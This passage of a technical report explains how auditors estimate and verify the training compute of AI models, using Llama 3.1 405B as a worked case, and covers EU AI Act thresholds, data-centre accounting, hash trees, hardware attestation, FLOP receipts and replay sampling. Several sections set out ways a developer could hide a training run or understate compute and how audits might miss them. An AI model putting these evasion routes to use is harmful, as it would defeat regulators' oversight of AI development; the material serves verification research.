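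*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the simple formula with a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% more than the formula.

### Counting the machine time

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. The auditor needs scheduler or GPU-hour records for N and L, the chip's data sheet for H, and the trainer's throughput measurements for U.

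Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 GPUs for the 405-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed in bfloat16 as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At full speed, the GPUs could therefore have performed 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The answer then depends on utilization:

| Utilization | Where the figure comes from | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
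|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low end of the usual range, according to Erben and colleagues | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 38% | Meta, for 131,072-token sequences | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 41% | Meta, for 8,192-token sequences on 16,384 GPUs | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 43% | Meta, for 8,192-token sequences on 8,192 GPUs | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | The Commission's assumption in its worked examples | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | High end of the usual range | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

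GPU-hours alone therefore leave a threefold range in the compute estimate. An auditor can narrow it with the timestamps in the metrics log. Meta reports about 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for its main configuration. At that speed, a step of 16.8 million tokens should take a little over six seconds. If the log shows ten seconds per step, the reported utilization is too high.

The peak speed can also cause large errors, because it depends on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in bfloat16, so using the wrong figure doubles or halves the estimate. If two jobs share a GPU, its utilization readings can't show how much each job used. Erben and colleagues also point out that the method misses work on hardware the trainer doesn't control, such as queries to another company's model over the internet.

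### Model utilization and hardware utilization

Utilization can mean model utilization, which counts only the operations the model needs, or hardware utilization, which counts every operation the chips execute. The two differ most when the software saves memory by recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass.

Suppose a trainer declares 10²⁵ FLOP, but counters built into the chips record 1.5 × 10²⁵. The trainer explains that it recomputed the activations. Recomputing all of them once repeats the forward pass, which accounts for two of the six operations per weight. That raises the total by a third, to about 1.33 × 10²⁵, and leaves about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained. Attention and repeated steps might account for the rest, but the auditor would need the training settings and restart records to find out.

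The same confusion can arise without counters. If model utilization is 40% and the trainer recomputes every activation, hardware utilization is about 53%. An auditor who puts 53% into the formula will get an estimate a third higher than the trainer's, even though both measurements are correct.

Meta reports model utilization. It trained on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations in this way, so the two kinds of utilization should have been close for most of the run.

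### The missing GPU-hours in the Llama calculation

Dividing the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the first method by the 1.1 × 10²⁶ possible at full speed gives an implied utilization of 34.5%. This is lower than any of the figures Meta reports. At 41%, the declared training would have needed about 26 million GPU-hours, and the model card lists 4.9 million more. There are several possible reasons:

- Meta's utilization figures may include attention, in which case the operation count should include it too. With the detailed total of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the implied utilization rises to 37%.
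- The GPU-hours may include time when the job was down or repeating lost work. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At exactly 90%, a utilization of 41% during training would average out at 37%.
- Meta used about 800 billion tokens to teach the model to handle longer texts. One passage in its paper seems to add these to the 15.6 trillion, while another gives 15.6 trillion for pretraining as a whole. If they are extra, they raise the simple operation count by about 5%.
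- The model card gives the total GPU time for "training each model", which may include fine-tuning after pretraining. The 15.6 trillion tokens don't.
- The utilization figures describe three configurations, and the average over the whole run may have been lower. Speed also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because the GPUs ran more slowly in the midday heat.
- Some of the GPU-hours may have gone to abandoned attempts or other work.

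The first two alone would be enough. If the run needed 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and useful training took up 90% of the time, utilization during training was about 41%. This is plausible, but the published totals can't confirm it. An auditor would need to match the scheduler's records with the restart log.

### How much work restarts discard

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If it had saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each interruption would have discarded 15 minutes of work on average, and all of them together would have discarded about 105 hours, or 8% of the 54 days. On 16,384 GPUs, that is 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the AI Act's threshold.

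Meta's real losses were probably smaller. If useful training took up more than 90% of the time, the job lost less than 130 hours from all causes. If it had discarded 105 of those hours, it would have had only about three minutes to restart after each of the 466 planned and unplanned interruptions. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures reduced utilization by about 1%, or about 13 hours over the 54 days. Keeping losses that low would require a checkpoint every few minutes.

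The two estimates treat discarded steps differently. The operation count leaves them out if D includes only tokens that contributed to the final model. The machine-time estimate includes them if U is the speed while the job was running, but leaves them out if U is the useful output averaged over the whole period. Two people with the same records can therefore get different totals even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

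### What the European Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines do not specify whether discarded steps count. Their general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, especially any that directly contributed to updating its parameters. The steps lost in a crash updated parameters, but the trainer then restored an earlier version, discarding those updates. The more natural reading is probably that the developer may leave these steps out.

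The nearest examples in the guidelines support different answers. A developer who generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten must normally count the compute for all 100, because choosing the ten required all of them. But the developer need not count the compute for experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them. Steps lost in a crash don't fit either example well. A branch that engineers abandoned after a loss spike is closer to the second. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out discarded branches, although their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

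The guidelines are clearer about recomputed activations, which a developer need not count. The same exemption covers model evaluations and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in fine-tuning. The trainer in the earlier example could therefore declare 10²⁵ FLOP even though the chips had executed more.

The Commission accepts any estimation method if the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value can be between about 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵. Both Llama estimates fall within that range.

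The margin matters more near the threshold. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the margin allows a true value of up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, so the model could be over the threshold even if the developer estimated honestly. The margin exists because precise estimates can be difficult, especially before training ends. A developer that knows the total may not subtract 30% from it, and developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

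### Two estimates can agree on a false total

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and compare them. When developers disclose enough information, the two normally differ by no more than a factor of two. They treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. That test would catch only extreme cases. It would miss a developer who used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁴, which is a difference of just over threefold.

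The estimates are also less independent than they look, because trainers use the model's size to calculate utilization. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, then divide by the chips' combined peak speed.

If a developer trained Llama 3.1 405B but reported a model with 100 billion parameters, the first method would give 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. The reported utilization would fall from 41% to about 10%, and the second method would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates would still agree about as closely as they do with the true parameter count.

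The auditor might find 10% suspiciously low, so the trainer could also report only a quarter of the GPU-hours. Both estimates would then look normal, but about 23 million GPU-hours would be missing from the data centre's records.

### Accounting for the whole data centre

Compute accounting is designed to find those missing hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a basic procedure in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the auditor checks the entries, and the data centre then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

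Take an invented data centre with 20,000 H100s over 90 days:

| Entry | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 43.2 |
| Declared training run, including restarts | 30.0 |
| Running models for users | 7.0 |
| Experiments and evaluations | 2.5 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.5 |
| Unexplained | 2.2 |

The auditor should assume that any hidden run was efficient. At 60% utilization in bfloat16, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours, more than the 2.2 million that are unexplained. In an 8-bit format, the same run could need half as many GPU-hours, which is close to the unexplained amount. If the declared training run used 10% less than the table shows, the unexplained amount would rise by 3 million to 5.2 million GPU-hours, enough for a hidden run of this size in either format.

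Unexplained compute usually matters more than an error in one declared run. If Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B were wrong by 8%, the model would still be far above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same rules would apply. But if the same amount of compute were unexplained, it could have gone into a model the auditor didn't know about.

Larger sites need more precise accounts. In a year, 100,000 H100s provide 876 million GPU-hours. A hidden run of 4.7 million GPU-hours would be about 0.5% of that, so a 30% error margin, which may be reasonable for classifying one model, would be too wide to detect it. A trainer could also divide a hidden run among several sites, leaving only a small gap at each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of around 5,000 chips might be able to carry out a large run together.

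A trainer that wanted to hide a second model from this accounting would overstate the machine time its declared work needed, rather than understate one model's compute. It could, for example, claim poor utilization or many restarts. The gap of 4.9 million GPU-hours in the Llama calculation probably has innocent explanations, but it shows how much machine time an ordinary run can leave unaccounted for.

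The auditor should therefore work out how much machine time the declared run would have needed if it had been efficient, and ask for evidence of how the remaining time was used. Nobody yet has an accepted way to calculate the best utilization a particular workload could achieve on a particular cluster, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list this as an open problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

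A log for each GPU would help, but hardware fails so often in very large clusters that it would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators consider accepting averages. Averages may be enough to check one model's total compute, but they are much less useful for accounting because they can't show which chips were free and when.

### Evidence from outside the trainer's logs

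An auditor who relies only on the trainer's register can't detect a chip or a job that the trainer left out. Several kinds of outside evidence could help:

| Evidence | What it can show | Precision | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The most compute a site could have provided | Potentially exact for chips that inspectors count | Whether the trainer has chips elsewhere |
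| Cloud provider's records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Good for chip-hours, but only an upper limit on training FLOP | Whether the customer also used other providers |
| Power readings | When the chips were busy, and roughly how busy | Good for energy, much weaker for FLOP | Whether they can identify a workload that someone has disguised |
| Network measurements | Whether the chips exchanged as much data as training needs | Good for bytes, indirect for FLOP | Whether they can confirm that only the declared work ran |

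**Chip inventories.** Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. Multiplying the count by the length of the audit gives the capacity figure at the top of the account. This is the simplest of these measurements and needs no new technology.

Showing that no other chips exist is harder. Chip makers' sales records and public announcements can help. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, more than 20 times as many as it used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reporting rules may miss important clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at bfloat16 speed, roughly six times as many as in the Llama cluster.

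Cloud providers already measure usage for billing, so they could confirm a customer's GPU-hours without seeing its model or data. They would still have to assume a utilization rate to convert those hours into FLOP. European regulators would face a further problem because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

Auditors can use power readings to catch a very large false claim about GPU-hours, but not to settle a dispute over a few per cent. Meta's model card lists a peak of 700 watts per GPU. At that rate, 30.84 million GPU-hours would use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, not counting CPUs, networking and cooling. If the GPUs had averaged 600 watts, the same energy would correspond to about 36 million GPU-hours. An error of 100 watts in the assumed average could therefore create or hide a gap of about 5 million GPU-hours.

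The timing of power use may be more informative. Meta reports that power demand can change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs pause for a checkpoint, or when a job starts or stops. An auditor could compare the times of these changes with the restart times in the trainer's log.

Identifying the workload itself would be harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classifying a workload from its power use is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the auditor. Temporary access to the code might help, because the auditor could first record the power patterns of known workloads.

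**Network measurements.** Training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. For Llama 3.1 405B, a full set of gradients at 32-bit precision is about 1.6 terabytes, and the groups of chips training the model have to combine their gradients at every step, roughly every six seconds. A finished model can answer users' questions on one group of chips, with only text going in and out.

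Auditors could use this difference to prevent hidden training as well as to detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Sending 1.6 terabytes over a link that carries 1 gigabyte per second would take nearly half an hour. The proposal would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, but new training methods that exchange less data could make it less effective.

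Traffic is a poor measure of FLOP, however, because the size of the gradients depends on the number of parameters. If a trainer doubles the tokens in each batch, the compute per step doubles but the gradient traffic stays the same. Baker and colleagues describe devices called network taps that would copy the data passing between chips, so that an auditor could compare it with the declared workload. Nobody has yet solved the problem of showing from those copies that a cluster ran nothing else.

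The power and network methods have no established error margin against a trainer who is trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues report that many of the technologies they review have not been built or stress-tested, and they expect that trainers could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready because these need no new technology. How well such programmes and interviews would work depends on how many people know about a hidden run and how loyal those people are.

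## What do hashes, signatures and hardware attestation prove about a record?

Hashes and signatures can prove that a record is the same one the trainer committed to earlier. Hardware attestation adds evidence about which chip and software produced it. Neither guarantees that the original record was accurate, so a corrupted or invented checkpoint can still pass these checks.

### Sealing a four-step log

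A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, whether the input is one log entry or a 2.3 TB checkpoint. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash. Simple checksums also catch accidental damage, but a forger can often construct a second file with the same checksum. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

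In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry together with the previous hash. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the formula:

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

Here H is the hash function, eⱼ is entry *j*, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a string of zeros. The table shows an invented log of four steps, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

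| Step | Loss | Chain value | Chain value after someone changes step 2's loss to 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 2.35 | a904 | 3fd2 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 52bb | e816 |
| 4 | 2.28 | d06f | 19a7 |

The edit changes the chain value at step 2 and every later step. An auditor who had kept only the last value, d06f, would notice the edit. But to check step 2 against that value, the auditor would also need the entries for steps 3 and 4. With a million steps, checking step 2 would mean disclosing most of the log.

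A Merkle tree, also called a hash tree, avoids this by hashing the entries separately and then combining the hashes in pairs:

```
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1    h2    h3    h4
      |     |     |     |
    step 1 step 2 step 3 step 4
```

Editing step 2 changes h2, h12 and the root, while the other hashes stay the same. If the auditor already holds the root, the trainer can prove what step 2's entry was without disclosing the others:

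1. The trainer hands over the entry for step 2, along with h1 and h34.
2. The auditor hashes the entry to get h2, then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12.
3. The auditor hashes h12 and h34 together and compares the result with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20.

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed a hash tree for training records. It covers the settings, hashes of the training data and, for each checkpoint, the weights, the step count and the list of examples used next. The trainer signs the root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that root.

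Intermediate hashes can reveal the contents of short entries, although Berghoff writes that they reveal nothing about the data beneath them. If step 1 contains only a step number and a loss to two decimal places, the auditor could hash a few hundred plausible losses and see which one gives h1. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

### When to lodge the commitment

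A trainer that keeps its own hashes can edit the log and recalculate the hashes. Kao, whose company works on such audit systems, measured 28.4 microseconds to hash and sign one synthetic entry on a single processor thread. At that speed, a trainer could redo this for a log of 1.2 million steps in about 34 seconds.

The trainer therefore has to deposit a commitment, such as the root, with an outside party, which could be the auditor, a regulator or a public log that nobody can rewrite. A root is only 32 bytes, and if the entries include random numbers, it reveals nothing useful about the run.

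The trainer must give the auditor the root of the hash tree before the auditor chooses what to inspect. Suppose a run has 100 intervals between checkpoints, and the trainer invented most of them. If the auditor asks for interval 37 before receiving the root, the trainer can compute that interval properly and then build a tree around it, using about 1% of the compute needed for the full run. If the auditor already has the root, the trainer can present only the version of interval 37 that was used to compute it. For the same reason, Berghoff requires that the trainer not know in advance which intervals the auditor will check.

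A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not when someone made it. If a trainer lodges a single root at the end of a 90-day run, it has had up to 90 days to revise the record. Hourly commitments would leave much less time. Kao reports that lodging commitments in batches costs 10 to 100 times less than lodging one for each event, so hourly commitments should be affordable.

A trainer could also commit to several versions of its log and later present the most convenient one. An auditor can prevent this by accepting only one registered series of commitments for each site, with each commitment covering the one before. If there are several auditors, they should compare the commitments they hold, in case the trainer gave them different ones.

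### A false record can have a valid seal

If a faulty GPU has damaged the weights, the hash of the next checkpoint is still valid because it matches the damaged weights in the file. The hash would also be valid if a trainer had never run the training steps and had filled the file with plausible numbers. An auditor who checked only the hashes couldn't tell either file from a sound checkpoint.

Berghoff describes an attack in which the trainer seals a record showing an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints, when the run took many more. Berghoff was worried about malicious training examples hidden in the extra steps, but the same false entry would also understate the run's compute. The auditor has to replay the interval to confirm the number of steps.

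A seal also cannot reveal a run that the trainer never logged. If the entries in a sealed log are numbered, an auditor can detect a deletion from the gap in the numbering, but a second, unrecorded run leaves no gap.

Sealing a record early can still help an honest trainer. If engineers find a faulty chip and submit a cryptographic commitment to the incident record that day, the trainer can later show that it didn't invent the fault after an auditor found a mismatch.

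### Tamper-evident logging and its cost

An intruder who breaks into a machine may edit its log before the next commitment. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable by sealing each entry as soon as the machine creates it. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a system called Nitro, which works as follows:

1. The machine and the auditor start with the same secret key.
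2. For each entry, the machine calculates a tag from the entry, the current key and the previous tag.
3. The machine immediately replaces the key and overwrites the old one. Nobody can work backwards from the new key to the old.
4. From time to time, the machine saves an encrypted copy of the latest tag, which helps the auditor find where any tampering began.

An intruder who takes control at entry 5,000 can write false entries from then on but lacks the keys to alter earlier ones undetected.

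The researchers compared Nitro with earlier systems in seven stress tests, which generated log entries very quickly:

| System | Tamper-evident? | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

QuickLog2 increased the test programs' processor time by 16% to 895%. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better under stress and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary tests, such as web browsing. They tried 1,764 combinations of buffer sizes and timings, and the combination they chose had an average overhead below 32% in the stress tests.

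These tests recorded programs' requests to the operating system, which can arrive many thousands of times per second. A training log that gains one entry every few seconds would take far less work.

Lost entries can also lead to a false accusation of tampering. If a machine tags an entry and then loses it because a buffer is full, the tags won't match the surviving log.

Nitro assumes that an intruder couldn't read the machine's secrets before taking control. A trainer that runs its own machines has control from the start, so it could copy the first key and later produce valid tags for any log. Nitro is therefore better suited to protecting a log from outsiders, or to machines run by an independent cloud provider.

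### Records that carry their own numerical checks

A sealed record is more useful if it also contains evidence that the arithmetic was right. Alpay and Başaran (2026) built such records for hardware benchmarks in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. Each reported number has a hash link to the measurement behind it and to a check of the calculation, and anyone with the archive can follow these links offline. In their example, a Merkle tree covers 70 reported numbers, and confirming any one takes seven hashes.

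A variation on the row-sum check can test a matrix multiplication C = AB. It multiplies both sides by columns of random numbers, **x**, instead of a column of ones, and compares A(B**x**) with C**x**. Errors in the same row are then very unlikely to cancel out. The tolerance was set at three times the largest difference measured on correct products.

In one test with 16-bit numbers, a correct product gave a difference of 0.0003, within the tolerance of about 0.0006. After the researchers flipped one bit in the product, the difference rose to 0.002 and the check rejected it.

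Alpay and Başaran then attacked their own check. They had published the random numbers in advance so that others could repeat the test, but this also let a dishonest producer design an error around them. They constructed a product that was wrong by 50% of its overall size, and it passed. When they put the same error on four matching copies, all four passed, and comparing the copies didn't reveal the error because they still agreed.

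Calculating the random numbers from a hash of the claimed product solved the problem, because the producer then has to commit to its answer before it can know the numbers. The difference rose to 0.64, and the check rejected all four copies.

Alpay and Başaran tested these records on single GPUs and one pair, but not on training runs. A valid check shows that C is the product of A and B within the tolerance, but not that the multiplication belonged to the declared run. The check is also reliable only if nobody has physically tampered with the machine doing the checking. They recommend combining the records with a hardware-protected key to deal with such tampering.

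### What hardware attestation covers

Hardware attestation uses a key inside a chip to sign a description of the software that the chip has loaded. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how companies are applying it to training records:

1. When the machine starts, keys held in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the initial software.
2. They also sign a temporary key for that session.
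3. The session key signs any code or data that the machine loads later for training.
4. The auditor compares the signatures with detailed logs of the software and data.

If everything matches, the auditor has evidence that a particular machine ran the declared software on the declared data. This is much stronger than a trainer's signature alone, but it depends on several things working as intended:

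| What the auditor has to trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | It could vouch for a key that isn't inside a genuine chip |
| The protection around the key | Someone who extracts the key can sign false records |
| The startup process | An attacker could disturb the chip's voltage during a signature check and load unauthorized firmware |
| The approved software | It may contain a bug or record the wrong quantity |
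| The arithmetic circuits | They may return a wrong result without an error |

The last two rows show why attestation doesn't rule out a wrong result. The signatures identify the code and data, but signing them doesn't involve rerunning the calculations. If a faulty circuit returns a wrong number, the program continues with that number, and the machine can still sign the resulting checkpoint. Similarly, attestation of the BLOOM run would have correctly identified the version of DeepSpeed that made the model's LayerNorm weights diverge.

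Petrie and Aarne suggest that a separate processor could recalculate a random sample of the results. To keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, it would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Checking a sample might catch a GPU that often makes mistakes, but probably not one that rarely does.

Attestation also can't show what happened on machines that didn't use it. As of April 2025, NVIDIA's early-access system supported only one server at a time, but a large training run needs thousands of chips. NVIDIA didn't claim the system could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of attestation may be secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a capable state with unrestricted access to the machines.

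### Receipts that count FLOP

Petrie and Aarne also sketch a way to produce the chip-level receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. In their design, a secure device sits between each AI chip and the network, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. The device keeps a FLOP count for its own chip and, whenever it sends data, attaches a log of all the counts it has.

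The log needs a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the message carried only a total of 3,000, chip A's device might add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate entries, the device adds only chip B's 1,000 to its own 2,000. If two messages give different counts for the same chip, the device keeps the higher one.

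Data from outside the cluster creates another problem. A trainer could stop one run, load its weights into a new run as ordinary "data" and restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences:

- **An explanation.** The device records a hash of the outside data. An auditor later confirms that the data with this hash came from a legitimate source, for example by examining a sample.
- **A delay.** The device accepts only data whose hash someone lodged publicly a certain time earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, the researchers estimate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through a series of restarts would take at least 30 months.

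The design would allow small amounts of unexplained data, but the devices would log them so that they couldn't build up unnoticed.

Each chip's entry needs 16 bytes for an identifier and 12 for its FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne estimate that entries for a million sources would take up about 30 MB. Entries for the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would take up less than half a megabyte. By comparison, recording every operation on 100,000 chips could produce about 1 GB of data per second.

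The total on a receipt could still differ from the figure a developer has to report. A counter that measures every operation would include recomputed activations, which the European Commission leaves out. If a job crashes and returns to an earlier checkpoint while the chip stays on, the chip's counter keeps the discarded steps. If the chip restarts with a new identifier and a count of zero, the receipt saved with the checkpoint won't include those steps.

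The secure devices could combine their counts and sign a claim such as "less than 10²⁵ FLOP" without revealing the exact total. A tamper-proof enclosure would erase the signing key if someone tried to open it.

As of April 2025, this system was still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne assume the device can count FLOP. They suggest it could do so with hardware counters, code inspection or power measurements, and the prototype they mention measures power. Enclosures that respond to tampering already exist for small cryptographic processors, but engineers would have to adapt them to the size and heat of AI chips.

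Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with the whole system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development, from when a manufacturer starts work. Modified network cards could be ready sooner because other companies could make them and fit them to existing machines, but data-centre operators would have to cooperate.

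## How can an auditor check a training record without repeating the run?

An auditor can replay a small random sample of the recorded segments. If the trainer invented 10% of them, replaying 29 gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one, however long the run was. This method will usually miss a single false step, and the trainer has to disclose checkpoints and data for every segment the auditor picks. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid that disclosure, but nobody has yet demonstrated one for pretraining a large language model.

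### Commit, choose, replay, compare

The basic procedure has four stages:

1. The trainer saves full checkpoints, records which batches it used between them, and lodges a commitment to the whole record.
2. The auditor chooses segments at random, using random numbers that didn't exist when the trainer made the commitment.
3. For each chosen segment, the trainer hands over the starting checkpoint, the batches and the ending checkpoint. The auditor checks their hashes against the commitment.
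4. The auditor replays the segment from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the ending one.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) explain that an auditor can't simply train a second model and compare the two, because honest runs that start from different random weights end with different but valid weights. But if an auditor reruns a few steps from the same checkpoint with the same batches, the results should match except for small rounding differences.

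The auditor should also check that the segments form one continuous run. Otherwise a trainer could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. Each segment's ending state should match the next segment's starting state, and the last segment's ending state should match the submitted model. The auditor only needs to compare hashes, so they can check the whole record this way.

If the auditor announces during the run which segments it will check, so that the trainer can delete the other checkpoints, the auditor needs to avoid fixing the number of segments in advance. A trainer who knows that the auditor will check ten segments can stop training honestly after the tenth. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer cannot use earlier choices to predict later ones.

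### From Proof-of-Learning to chip snapshots

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this kind of check for machine learning in 2021 as Proof-of-Learning. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and the verifier replays part of the log. According to Xia and colleagues, the verifier prioritized the largest weight updates. Later researchers produced false records that passed early versions of the check and took less computation than honest training.

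Proof-of-Learning starts with a record and tests whether it describes real training. A compute auditor also needs to find training that has no record. Shavit addressed this in 2023 by connecting replay to the weight snapshots that he wanted chips to save:

1. Inspectors examine a random sample of the trainer's chips and collect hashes of the snapshots.
2. For each snapshot, the trainer supplies a hashed version of the training transcript that produced it.
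3. The two sides check, with high probability, that retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshot and that no other valid transcript could have.

An undeclared run would leave snapshots that match no declared transcript. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales, because a trainer could otherwise use chips that the inspectors didn't know about. He presented the scheme as a high-level design with several unsolved problems, including how to develop a new version of Proof-of-Learning. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by then, and many of them lacked the security features the scheme required.

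More recent designs also combine commitments with random sampling. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes collecting the evidence mainly with network taps and replaying samples on computers with no outside connection. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback to use if they mature.

### How many segments to check

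Suppose a record has N steps, of which k are false, and the auditor checks s different steps at random. The chance that the first choice misses every false step is (N − k)/N. If it does, the chance that the second also misses is (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The probability of choosing at least one false step is therefore:

P = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

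With 200 steps and 10 samples, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of choosing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.8% |
| 10 | 40.9% |
| 50 | 94.8% |

Xia and colleagues report the first three of these figures. For one false step, the formula reduces to s/N, here 10/200. To have a 95% chance of finding that step, an auditor would have to check 95% of the record, which is hardly better than repeating the run.

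In a long record, the result depends almost entirely on the share of steps that are false. If that share is f, the probability is approximately 1 − (1 − f)^s. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance is then:

| Share of the record that is false | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Random sampling works well against a trainer who invented a large part of a run, but it offers little protection against an isolated change, such as a few steps of training on forbidden data.

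In Berghoff's attack, the trainer understates the number of steps between two checkpoints, and may need to do so for only one interval. The weights would probably change more than usual over that interval, so an auditor has good reason to check the intervals with the largest changes as well as a random sample.

An honest trainer can also fail an audit because of undetected errors. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, and silent data corruption affected 20 of them. An auditor who replayed 29 random intervals would have about a 45% chance of choosing at least one affected interval. If the audit required an exact match, the trainer would then fail.

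To check one step, an auditor often has to replay several. If the trainer saved a checkpoint every five steps, checking step 13 means restoring step 10 and replaying steps 11, 12 and 13. The extra steps improve the odds of detection. For a test with five skipped updates among 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculated that ten randomly chosen steps had a 22.8% chance of including a skipped update, while the replays needed to check those ten steps had a 55% chance of including one.

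### Using the log to choose what to replay

ReplayAudit, the system that Xia and colleagues built for outsourced fine-tuning, uses the trainer's own log to decide where to look. It has five phases:

1. **Pre-commitment.** The client and the provider fix the starting model, the settings, the data and the rule for choosing samples.
2. **Training.** The provider hashes a record of every step and saves the full training state at regular intervals.
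3. **Sealing.** The provider combines the hashes into one commitment, which the auditor acknowledges.
4. **Challenge.** A random number generated after the sealing determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. **Replay.** The auditor replays each chosen step from the preceding checkpoint and compares the state, loss and update size with the record.

ReplayAudit guides its sampling with two figures for each step, the change in loss since the previous step and the size of the weight update. It measures how far each figure is from its median, divides by the typical spread, and adds the two results to get the step's score. In the experiments, the 15% of steps with the highest scores received about 80% of the samples. A step passes or fails only on its replay, so a high score isn't evidence of cheating.

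The researchers tested the whole procedure on their 100-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model. The auditor's program picked ten steps, accepted seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported a false update size. By then it had replayed 34 steps and taken about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the original training. Auditing such a short run saves little time, because loading the model and checking even a few steps takes a large part of the time needed to repeat the run.

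Xia and colleagues then measured when guided sampling saves time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, inserted different kinds of false steps, and worked out how many samples would give at least a 90% chance of choosing one:

| False steps | False steps among the top 15% | Uniform samples | Guided samples | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with the learning rate multiplied by four | 2 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
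| 10 with the learning rate multiplied by four | 5 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

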